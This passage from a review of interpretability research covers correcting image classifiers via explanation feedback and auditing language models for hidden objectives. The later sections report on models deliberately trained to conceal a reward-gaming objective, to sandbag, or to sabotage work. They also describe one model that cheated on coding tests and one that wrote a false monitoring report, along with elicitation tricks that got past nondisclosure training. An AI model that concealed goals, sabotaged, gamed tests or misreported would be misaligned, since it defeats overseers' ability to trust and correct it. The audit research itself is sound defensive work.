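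The philosophy students also needed a way to find out whether a single result was part of a pattern. Another PatchLens lesson could have people repeat the Colosseum patch with ten pairs of landmarks, predict each result beforehand, and count how often the answer changed.

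## Correcting an image classifier through its explanations

When a beginner patches an activation, the change affects only one prediction. A developer who finds that a classifier recognizes zebras by the grass behind them needs a lasting change to the model. Such a classifier is right for the wrong reasons, so it does well on photographs like its training data but fails on a zebra standing on sand. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a real case, a hip fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner.

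Researchers use the term "shortcuts" for cues like the grass and the scanner. Relabeling the photographs doesn't remove a shortcut, because the labels were already correct. The developer can instead correct the explanation by marking the grass as irrelevant and retraining the network not to rely on it.

### An early result with email

Correcting a model through its explanations worked first on a much simpler model than an image classifier. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) tested EluciDebug, a program that sorts emails. As *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* describes it, EluciDebug shows which words count toward "work" or "personal" and lets the user change their importance. Someone who finds a colleague's message about baseball among the work emails can raise the importance of "baseball"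 for personal mail, instead of only relabeling that one message.

Kim, Lee and Oh (2020) write in *Understanding Interactive and Explainable Feedback for Supporting Non-Experts with Data Preparation* that EluciDebug's users came to understand the system better and corrected its mistakes with fewer actions than people using a traditional learning tool. Designers of later tools would like to reproduce this gain in both the model and the user's understanding, measured against another tool.

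EluciDebug's model holds a separate weight for every word, so the weights that explain a prediction are also the ones a user adjusts to correct it. Users can't correct a deep image classifier this way, because it has no single weight for "grass" that they could turn down.

### Turning a mark into a change in the weights

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, solved this by adding the user's marks to the quantity that training minimizes:

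L = Σₙ [ −log pₙ + λ₁ Σ_d (A_nd · g_nd)² ] + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss, where pₙ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label of photograph n. In the second term, A_nd is 1 if the user marked pixel d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The gradient g_nd measures how quickly the network's output (the sum of its log probabilities for all classes) changes when that pixel changes slightly. This term therefore penalizes sensitivity to marked pixels. The last term penalizes large weights θᵢ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the three terms.

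A classifier with two features shows the effect. Suppose x₁ is 1 if an animal has stripes and −1 if not, and x₂ is 1 if it stands on grass and −1 if not. The classifier computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and gives "zebra" the probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−z) and "horse" the probability 1 − p. In the training photographs, every zebra has stripes and stands on grass, and every horse has neither. If the user marks grass as irrelevant, the loss penalizes the gradient for grass, which is (1 − 2p)w₂. The table compares two sets of weights, with λ₁ = 1 and the last term left out.

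| Weights for stripes and grass | Prediction loss per photograph | Penalty per photograph | Total | Probability of "zebra" for a zebra on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 2 and 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | 88% |

Both classifiers fit the training photographs equally well, so the prediction loss doesn't distinguish them. The usual penalty on large weights is even lower for the one that uses grass, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Only the user's mark favors the one that still recognizes a zebra on sand.

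The developer can't choose λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-out photographs if they contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the prediction loss and the penalty about equal. If λ₁ is far too high, the network stops learning the task and predicts no better than chance.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, moved the penalty from the pixels to the network's last convolutional layer, which the heatmap method Grad-CAM also uses. They also tried a method that needs no gradients. It adds copies of the photograph to the training data with the same label but the marked region scrambled, so that the region no longer predicts the label.

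### Corrections by a perfect user

Most of the evidence that these methods work comes from simulated users who never make a mistake. Ross and colleagues added a small gray square to one corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. A network's accuracy was 96 percent on ordinary test digits but only 55 percent on these. When the researchers marked every square as irrelevant, accuracy returned to normal.

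Schramowski and colleagues did the same with pictures of clothing. Accuracy was 48 percent without corrections, 82 percent with one scrambled copy of each image, and 85 percent with either three copies or the gradient penalty.

Their most realistic case involved photographs of sugar beet leaves, some infected with a fungus. A network sorted healthy from infected samples with 99 percent accuracy, but for infected ones it relied on the nutrient gel under the leaf. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, and the researchers used this one judgment to mark the background in every image. Accuracy fell to 95 percent after the correction.

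A drop like this can be a good sign, since the ordinary test images contain the same shortcut. The researchers had no images without the shortcut, so they replaced the background of the test images with an average color. With one color, the original network was right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing, while the corrected network was right 82 percent of the time. With another, the figures were 81 and 87 percent. A second network, which took ordinary color photographs as input instead of detailed light spectra, kept using the background under every setting the researchers tried.

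These experiments show that accurate marks can repair a network, but they can't show whether people would notice the fault, mark it correctly, or find the work worthwhile.

### Twelve developers and a green star

Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, had real users carry out the whole correction process. Their tool, DeepFuse, first lists the kinds of object that a classifier's heatmaps highlight, such as people, bicycles or dogs. The user says which kinds are relevant to the task, and DeepFuse sorts the heatmaps into reasonable and unreasonable ones. The user corrects this sorting, then confirms or redraws the suggested outline of the area the network should have used. Retraining takes hours, and afterward a dashboard compares the old and new networks.

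The researchers asked 12 people who build image classifiers, half from universities and half from industry, to repair a network that labeled photographs of people as male or female. They acknowledged the problems with such a classifier and chose it because its shortcuts are well known. They added another shortcut by placing a green star in the top left corner of a third of the training photographs of men. In the 500 photographs that participants inspected, and in the 500 used for the final test, all the women had a star and none of the men did. The network correctly labeled 74 percent of photographs without stars but labeled most of the women with stars as men.

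Participants spent about 25 minutes on average inspecting and marking heatmaps on the first day, then returned the next day to evaluate the result. The researchers also fine-tuned the network (trained it further) without using anyone's marks.

| Outcome on the test photographs | Original network | Fine-tuned without marks | Fine-tuned with marks (average of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 47.6% | 79.0% | 82.95% |
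| Overlap of heatmap and person, from 0 to 1 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Reasonable heatmaps | 51.8% | 79.4% | 89.55% |

All 12 participants ended up with a network that beat ordinary fine-tuning on all three measures. This is encouraging, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 31 points of the 35-point gain in accuracy. The marks added about 4 points, or 20 more photographs classified correctly out of 500.

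Sun and colleagues report that this difference is highly significant (p < 0.00001), but their test treats the single network without marks as if it were 12 separate results. Training the same network again with a different random start can shift its accuracy by a point or more, so comparing against several runs without marks would have been fairer.

The test photographs are a bigger problem. In both the photographs that participants marked and the test photographs, stars appeared only on women. If ordinary fine-tuning used the marked photographs, as its large gain suggests, the network could have replaced "a star means a man" with "a star means a woman" and scored well. The marks should discourage this, and the heatmaps did move toward people. But the final accuracy is higher than the original network's 74 percent on photographs without stars, so ignoring the star can't be the whole explanation.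 Testing the networks on photographs without stars, or with stars on both men and women, would show whether the shortcut was gone.

The improvement in the heatmaps is less surprising than the improvement in accuracy, because the network was trained directly to produce heatmaps that matched the marked outlines. It is also unclear how much the participants contributed, because an object detector suggested the outlines and participants could accept them unchanged. Training a network on the unedited suggestions would have shown what human judgment added, but Sun and colleagues didn't do this.

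### Did the developers understand more?

Participants rated DeepFuse 5.92 out of 7 for helping them understand the network's weaknesses and 6.08 for helping them improve the network. Compared with their current methods, they rated it 6.0 for making weaknesses easier to understand and 5.5 for improving the network, though two people preferred their current methods for the latter.

All 12 participants recognized the effect of the stars. That shows some understanding, but the researchers had chosen people who knew about such shortcuts and had discussed the problem with them beforehand. Participants didn't have to predict how the original or repaired network would treat new photographs, and they had no interface for comparing the two. The study therefore gives some evidence that the model improved, but very little about whether participants understood it better.

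Kim and colleagues measured both in a related task. They asked 31 non-experts to improve a classifier of three dog breeds by adding and removing training photographs. One group could see which photographs the current network got wrong and how it would classify any photograph they selected. A second group had explanations, including heatmaps, a third had both kinds of information, and a fourth had neither. Accuracy on a set of difficult photographs rose by 16 to 19 points in every group, with no significant difference between groups.

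Scores on questions about how to prepare training data rose significantly only in the two groups with explanations. Each group had only seven or eight people, so this doesn't establish that the explanations caused a larger gain. Because the heatmaps took too long to make, they came from a different, fixed network and couldn't explain the one participants were training. Several people noticed this and ignored the heatmaps.

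Participants deleted photographs in ways that should concern designers of correction tools. More than half of those who could see which photographs the network got wrong deleted them immediately, without asking why. Many also removed photographs that showed a person next to the dog. These deletions make a collection tidier, but a network trained on it may do worse with ordinary photographs, in which dogs often appear with people.

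### How a correction can go wrong

Schramowski and colleagues state that their method assumes faithful explanations and faithful user feedback. If the feedback is wrong, training will enforce the mistake. In the two-feature example, if a user marks stripes as irrelevant instead of grass, training would favor a weight of 0 for stripes and 2 for grass. That classifier still classifies every training photograph correctly, but it gives a zebra on sand only a 12 percent chance of being a zebra. Experts can make such mistakes, since even a plant biologist can't be sure which part of a leaf shows an infection before any spots appear. Half of the DeepFuse participants mentioned that deciding which parts of an image a network should use is subjective.

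An unfaithful heatmap can make a correction look successful when it isn't. Suppose a classifier adds 2 to its zebra score whenever more than half of a photograph is green. If the photograph is 80 percent green, changing one pixel slightly doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and so is the penalty. The heatmap leaves the grass uncolored even though the grass determined the answer. Replacing the background, as Schramowski and colleagues did, would reveal that the classifier still relies on the grass.

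The network may also replace one shortcut with another. Ross and colleagues made small colored images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Ordinary training always produced the corner rule. When they penalized the network for relying on the corners, it learned the top-row rule. Both rules were valid there, but a zebra classifier that can no longer use grass might rely on a fence that appears in the same photographs. Marking regions also doesn't help when the shortcut lies inside the object's outline. A user can't mark the color of a leaf as irrelevant and its spots as relevant if they cover the same pixels.

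Finally, the same effort might achieve more elsewhere. In one of Ross and colleagues' tests, marks that ruled out everything except the corners let a network reach 95 percent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. However, a program had made the marks, and they were perfect. When the marks ruled out the corners instead, the network needed more examples before it benefited.

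Choosing which images people label can also improve a classifier. Parise and Mac Namee, in *Explainable Interactive Machine Learning Medical Image Analysis*, compared ways of making this choice for medical images. On a set of pneumonia images, a network reached 80 percent accuracy when software chose images at random and 88 percent when it chose those for which the network's top two answers had the closest scores. On fracture images, this method did slightly worse than random choice. They simulated the labels, and they have not yet tried their plan to let clinicians accept or reject a network's prototypes with actual clinicians.

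In the green star case, people could instead spend the 25 minutes collecting photographs of women with stars and men without them. Nobody has compared this with marking heatmaps for the same length of time. One of the five engineers whom Sun and colleagues interviewed before designing DeepFuse said he probably wouldn't use a tool that took more effort than his current checks.

Ross and colleagues suggest a method that needs no marks. It trains a network, then trains another with a penalty for relying on whatever the first relied on most, and repeats. An expert then picks the network with the best reasons. With the decoy digits, the second network no longer relied on the gray squares, though some later ones did. Choosing among a few networks could take much less work than marking hundreds of heatmaps, but the expert still has to recognize a bad reason.

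### Correcting one case or removing a concept

Editing a concept value in a concept bottleneck model, as people did in the sparrow study, is quicker than retraining a network, but it corrects the prediction for only one photograph. It also repairs a different fault, a wrong value for a concept such as "stripes." A model that counts grass as evidence for "zebra" may have recognized the grass correctly. Setting "grass" to 0 would then give the right answer, but the value would be false.

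The user has to remove the concept to repair the second fault permanently. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a study in which people do this for two kinds of network, one that presents concepts as words and another that presents each concept as a set of ten image patches, much like a prototype network. Participants mark the concepts that seem irrelevant, such as snow for a network that recognizes wolves.

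Removing "snow" once applies to every photograph, which should take far less work than drawing outlines on hundreds of them, but it works only if the shortcut has its own entry in the list. The instructions also told participants that the networks had learned shortcuts, which someone repairing a network at work would not be told, and the researchers had deliberately added suspicious words to one of the lists.

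### Do people find the fault at all?

People can correct a model only after someone realizes it is defective. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to imagine testing products for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend selling the model.

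The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, depending on the type of heatmap. It was 1 or 2 for a model trained on wrong labels, mainly because people could see that its predictions were wrong. It was 2 or 3 for a model that relied on the background. Most participants said that this model's heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended it, perhaps because they didn't know how much an odd heatmap should count against a model that gets the answers right.

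People may be less forgiving when they know the right rule exactly. Schramowski and colleagues told 106 people a simple rule for classifying black-and-white patterns and showed them a simulated AI learning the task. Explanations that showed the AI settling on a wrong rule reduced trust even when all its answers were correct. The study didn't test repair, because participants couldn't correct the explanations.

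The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues looked at a harder and more common situation, in which the user doesn't know what the shortcut might be. They trained networks to rely on a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Then they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They told one of the two groups about possible shortcuts beforehand. Participants saw heatmaps, concept scores, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or only the predictions.

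None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned. Among those who had, the researchers found evidence that only concept scores helped, and only for shortcuts visible in the image. Measurements without human participants suggest why. A heatmap can't highlight a hospital tag that isn't in the X-ray, so a defective network looks much like a sound one until the user happens to open an image with the tag. Heatmaps also sometimes highlighted a shortcut that the network did not use, so a user of a tool like DeepFuse might try to repair a network that had nothing wrong with it.

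By this standard, the DeepFuse study was an easy case because the star was bright green, it appeared on half the photographs, and participants knew what sort of problem to look for.

More recent methods look for suspicious patterns across many examples, so that people don't have to find them one at a time. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) collects the sounds that recur in a classifier's explanations for a person to check. In its tests, this reliably exposed shortcuts, such as detecting applause by the laughter around it. *DEXTER* (2025) generates pictures and descriptions of what makes a classifier predict a given class. For one classifier's "dog sled" class, none of the five most important features included a sled.

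*UNBOX* (2026) automates input tests and doesn't use the network's internals. It adjusts a text description until the resulting images score as high as possible for a class. It found that a well-known classifier often recognizes a "snorkel" by water, waves or sea animals. If such a search works without access to activations, a developer might need the internals to repair a fault but not to find it.

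These methods make a shortcut easier to see, but that doesn't establish whether people will then reject or repair the model. In DEXTER's study, 100 people judged how its pictures related to what the classifier focused on, not whether the classifier was defective. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a more suitable measure, simulation accuracy, and applies it in three experiments with 1,150 online participants. One experiment uses a biased classifier of wolves and huskies that is wrong on half of the examples shown.

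### What people wanted to change

Designers of correction tools usually decide in advance what users may correct. Crisan, Shang and Brochu (2023), in *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes*, instead asked 20 people who work with data, half of them formally trained in machine learning, what they would change. Participants saw a table and three charts of 50 films that a simulated model had sorted into genres, with some deliberate mistakes. They could move, recolor, resize or rewrite anything, and a researcher acted as the model, updating the chart in response.

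Experts and non-experts mostly wanted to change the same things, namely the genres and the model's confidence in them. Nearly all of them also gave some films more than one genre, which the model didn't allow. Retraining on the existing labels would not have satisfied them, because they were objecting to how the model's designers had set up the task. Experts added more information of their own, such as weights marking which films mattered most.

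The two groups differed more in what they wanted to know before making a change. Non-experts asked for explanations of the model's behavior, while experts asked for measures of its performance. People in both groups expected the model to learn from a few corrections and wanted to decide when it updated. They also wanted to show how sure they were, for instance by making a dot slightly larger instead of typing an exact number. The marks in the penalty formula can't express this uncertainty because they are either 0 or 1, and one DeepFuse participant likewise asked for marks of different strengths.

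Two participants made no changes. One was an expert who preferred to write code, and the other was a non-expert who worried about imposing a personal view on the model. Two others had strong concerns about introducing bias. These worries seem reasonable, because training can make the model closely follow a mark that is wrong.

Several of Crisan and colleagues' participants wanted to leave comments for the machine-learning experts on their team instead of changing the model on their own. This suggests that non-experts could report problems and leave the corrections to experts. A radiologist, for example, could point out that heatmaps keep highlighting the hospital's tag, and an engineer could then test whether the network really uses the tag and choose between new marks and new images. The study can't show whether people would want to correct a network's reasons, because its participants saw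 no heatmaps and the model was not real.

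## Searching a language model for a hidden objective

The developers who repaired the classifier with the green star knew what kind of fault to look for, but an auditor who checks a language model before its release may know only that something could be wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on how networks compute their outputs, predicts that auditors who can examine a network's internals could be much more successful at finding rare but serious errors than those who only test its behavior, but it offers no experiment to support this. The closest thing to such an experiment is an exercise at Anthropic, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

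### Four teams and one model

The researchers trained a model to pursue an objective its users wouldn't want, and not to reveal it when asked. Broadly, the model favored whatever it had learned would score well with automated graders, even when this made its answers worse. The objective produced dozens of odd habits, and to win, a team had to find their common cause.

Four teams had up to three days to look for concerning behaviors in the model and the reasons for them. They were not told what the objective was or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, so they could examine its activations and search the texts it had learned from. All three found the objective, but the fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not.

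The winning teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and conversational tricks that got around the model's training not to disclose the objective. One has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out information that is missing from its replies as an assistant.

### What the sparse autoencoders added

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the successful interpretability tools in this exercise worked by helping auditors trace the model's odd behavior back to its training data. An auditor can note which features are active during a strange reply, then read the training texts that activate those features most strongly.

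Searching the training data was unusually rewarding with this model. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, acknowledges that many of the training documents more or less stated the objective, so an auditor who found one would immediately understand most of what was going on. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Fabien Roger says that searching the data by meaning obviously helped a great deal with this model.

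Searching the training data might therefore have been enough, without any access to activations. But auditors have to know what to search for, and Marks argues that forming the right hypothesis is almost all the work in an audit. A feature that points to an unexpected topic could suggest that hypothesis. No team had the training data without the weights, so we can't tell from this exercise how often people would have thought of a good query unaided.

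Plain questioning looks less promising. When AI agents later repeated the exercise without the training data, they won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders also seem to have contributed little when there was no training data for them to lead to. However, the model could state its objective if someone found the right way to elicit it, so the fourth team's failure doesn't prove that questioning can't work.

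### Why the exercise can't isolate access to internals

The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, and the lack of either could explain its failure. Even the combined effect of lacking both is uncertain, because if access had made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The teams also consisted of different people, and one good early guess can decide whether an audit succeeds.

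A proper test would need many teams for each of the four combinations of access: internals only, training data only, both, or neither. If access to internals raised the success rate from 30 to 60 percent, researchers would need about 40 teams with access and 40 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is unrealistic for now. Marks estimates that building the one model took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and nobody can audit it a second time after learning its hidden objective.

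No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned human auditors to work with or without a model's internals. In the other well-known exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a single team with some access to internals judged whether each of five models was deliberately underperforming, and it was wrong about most of them.

### What experts can do by hand

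Auditors outside the large laboratories can do some of this work on open models through Neuronpedia, a public website. They can look up a feature, read the texts that activate it most strongly, and use it to steer some models. Looking up a feature and reading its texts are selection, and steering is an internal edit.

Circuit tracing tools draw a graph of the features that contributed to an output, with links showing the estimated influence of one feature on the next. The user can then turn a feature up or down and check whether the output changes as the graph implies. This takes skill and time, and each graph covers only one output. The method also relies on feature labels, which can mislead people about what a feature does, as the work on chatbot sliders showed.

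An auditor who doesn't know what to look for may have to go through thousands of features, so it makes sense to give the tools to an AI agent, a language model that plans its own steps and runs software. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* describes agents that propose competing explanations of a feature and test them with new prompts. This method produced better explanations than a single attempt at labeling.

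### Agents as auditors

Researchers can repeat an audit with agents as often as they like, because each run starts without knowledge of the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data won the 2025 exercise in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. The researchers had developed the agent on the same exercise, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

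*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or arguing against AI regulation, and further training had made it less likely to reveal the behavior when asked. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Every set let the agent chat with the model, and most included one additional tool. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

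| Added to ordinary chat | Access to internals | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many generated texts | No | 58.0% |
| Having it write the user's messages, from many generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing many generated openings onto its replies | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

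The three best tools all test the model on a varied set of prompts, which a second language model wrote and ran before returning the results. When the agent had to think of the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat (34.5 to 35.0 percent). Much of the benefit evidently came from trying many inputs, which requires no access to activations.

The effect of tools that used internals depended on how the models had been trained. The researchers trained half the models on documents that described the behavior and half on conversations that demonstrated it. Among models with the weaker training against disclosure, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for document-trained models, but made almost no difference for conversation-trained ones (34.4 percent, compared with 33.5). With stronger training against disclosure, agents did 3.5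 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

The model in the 2025 exercise had also learned from documents describing its behavior, so its hidden objective may have been unusually easy to find with interpretability tools.

### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool can reveal and what an agent achieves with it. Among their explanations are that agents often neglect a tool and that other tools distract them. Agents never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Steering toward honesty often made a model admit to faults it didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

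Agents also fail to turn evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. One of its sparse autoencoder features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

Sparse autoencoders occasionally made a large difference. For one model that argued against AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8. But forced openings and text completion with generated prompts each succeeded in 15 of 16. Across the benchmark, sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model.

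Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a more capable agent might use the same tools better. A tool can also fail because it reveals nothing that the auditor couldn't learn from the model's replies. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in *Pando* by training 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts, and some learned no explanation.

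An agent saw ten decisions by a model and predicted the model's decisions on new cases. In some conditions, it also saw the model's explanations or the output of one interpretability tool. Truthful explanations worked at least as well as any tool. When explanations were missing or misleading, gradient-based tools, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each fact, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which facts were in the input and their values, rather than which facts determined the decision.

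Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, and Y the model's decision on a new case X. The gain in accuracy for an ideal predictor is at most

√[ ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) ]

where I measures how much the tool's output reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X already reveal. If I is 0.02 (in natural units), the gain can't exceed √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If I is zero, the tool is useless for this task however clear its display is. The human-complementary value in the decision-theoretic framework expresses a similar idea. Real auditors are not ideal predictors, so a tool could still help them by drawing attention to something they had overlooked.

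The rules in this experiment were simple and artificial. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that struggle in such favorable conditions are unlikely to work in harder audits. This inference is reasonable for simple rules, but a complicated objective might leave clearer traces in the activations than a threshold on a car's price.

### Reading activations as sentences

Tools that describe activations in sentences leave auditors with less to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two language models. The first turns an activation **a** into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If **â** is the result, training minimizes the average of

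‖**a** − **â**‖²

This resembles the objective of a sparse autoencoder, with a text in place of the list of features. The second model can use the texts to recover 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

This objective does not require the text to be true, and the texts sometimes contain invented details. One description of an activation from a poem about a rabbit mentioned someone in a white jacket, who did not appear in the prompt. Auditors can catch such errors by rereading the prompt, but they have no comparable way to check a claim about the model's reasoning. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across several descriptions and then test them by other methods.

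An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. When researchers investigated, the descriptions suggested that the model had come to represent the user as a non-native speaker of English. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

In the 2025 exercise, agents without the training data found the objective 12 to 15 percent of the time with this tool and less than 3 percent of the time without the tool. This is probably the best evidence so far that a model's internals can provide something that conversation and a search of the data don't. However, the result comes from a single model, and agents with the tool still usually failed.

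A later paper, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), studied behaviors that nobody had deliberately trained, such as an unexpected coding mistake. An agent read a transcript and judged whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behavior. Some agents could also consult a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing exercises, but here none improved on reading the transcript alone. The result held for two target models and three families of agent, including the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

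The tools usually described both the behavior and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never stated that one caused the other. An auditor who can run the model could find out whether the prompt caused the behavior by changing the prompt and sampling new replies. Karvonen and colleagues point out that auditors mostly use such tools where they can't run this check, for example to find out whether a model suspected that it was being tested. The results don't show that the tools fail in these cases, but they suggest that it is risky to accept a causal explanation because a tool's description sounds convincing.

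Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that performance on auditing tasks improves early in training but can later decline on some of them. They also reduced the number of false claims and improved results by drawing on several layers and word positions at once.

### Asking the model to explain itself

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes another approach, agentic interpretability, in which the model under study actively helps a person understand it through a conversation of several turns. The model keeps track of what the person knows and adapts its explanations to that. For example, if a chess player understands sacrifices but not positional play, the model might set puzzles that lead up to an unfamiliar strategy.

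In its basic form this is selection, but Kim and colleagues also imagine combining it with internal edits, which they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would change an activation, ask the model to explain the effect, and compare its explanation with the change they made. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanation consistent with evidence it didn't control. The idea is attractive, but their examples are hypothetical.

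Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviors, so they consider direct inspection of the internals a better choice for finding deception or hidden goals. Even an honest model may not know why it behaves as it does. The experiment with hidden rules supports their view. Explanations were as good as any tool when they were truthful but could mislead when they were not, and an auditor can't tell in advance which kind of model they have.

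Testing the approach would be difficult too. The person's replies shape the explanation, so each person gets a different one, and a comparison group given a fixed display would have to read a conversation written for somebody else. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring simulation accuracy, with language models standing in for people during development. Like auditing agents, these stand-ins are an imperfect guide to how people would perform. Anthropic's agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways that a person wouldn't, and Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on Marks's essay, notes that a tool could help an agent a great deal by saving it effort but barely help a person who could try harder.

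### What the person still decides

The clearest evidence on how to divide the work between a person and an agent comes from an audit that didn't use the models' internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic with little effort to hide it, and added two harmless models. An agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, with scores and a summary report. A researcher who normally does such audits then had two hours to judge the five models.

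The researcher identified all five correctly. The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including their own statements that they intended sabotage, but this evidence was hard to see among thousands of conversations in which all the models sometimes behaved erratically. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores. One experienced auditor is too few to show how well people do this in general, but the example shows that a summary can leave out clear evidence.

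People also decide what counts as a problem. Another of Anthropic's agents uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviors, but a person had to review the many possibly concerning conversations it produced. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes that experts in a subject, such as medicine, should question a model and direct corrections while software handles the internals. A doctor may recognize a dangerous recommendation that an interpretability researcher would miss, but would still need someone else to check the software's account of the internals.

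Finally, the auditor has to decide how much evidence is enough. In the sabotage audit, the researcher put the chance that each saboteur was trying to cause harm above 97 percent and would have tried hard to block its broad release. The researcher was less certain about the two harmless models, giving each less than a 50 percent chance of being a saboteur. One of them had written a plainly false report while monitoring another system. In a real audit, that would have called for more investigation before anyone approved the model.

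## Comparing the cases

The table summarizes the main study for each of the seven needs.

| Need | Users | Internals shown | Degree of interaction | Comparison group | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a model | 107 lay people | None | Selection | Same explanations in one report | Simulation accuracy | Better |
| Judging a prediction | 18 people who knew machine learning | Matching image patches | Internal edit | Fixed explanations | Decision accuracy | No clear difference |
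| Correcting a chatbot's assumptions | 19 people, mostly students and researchers | Probe readings for four attributes | Internal edit | Plain chat | Ratings | Users liked it |
| Noticing behavioral change | 246 people | Scores for six traits | Selection | No display, or a fixed snapshot | Calibration error against the same scores | Smaller error |
| Learning how a language model works | 61 beginners | Top-ranked words at each layer | Internal edit | Another interactive tool | Quiz score | No clear difference |
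| Repairing a classifier | 12 developers | Heatmaps | Lasting correction | Retraining without marks | Accuracy of the model | Slightly better |
| Auditing a model | Four expert teams | Activations and features | Selection and internal edits | One team with neither weights nor training data | Finding the hidden objective | Only that team failed |

Interaction clearly beat a fixed display of the same content in only one case. In that case, people clicked on questions about a model that was not a deep network, and they saw none of its internals. The experiment with bird photographs also included a group that saw fixed explanations, but its result was inconclusive.

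In most of the other cases, the interactive group differed from its comparison group in more than interaction. The updated trait display added a history panel and cues, the two tools for beginners taught different lessons, and the successful auditors had the training data as well as the model's weights. People also spent longer with the adjustable profiles in the admissions experiment and with the chats that He and colleagues tested. Novelty may have raised the ratings of the chatbot controls, which participants probably used last. Most of the studies lasted only one or two sessions, so they can't show whether people keep using such controls once the novelty wears off.

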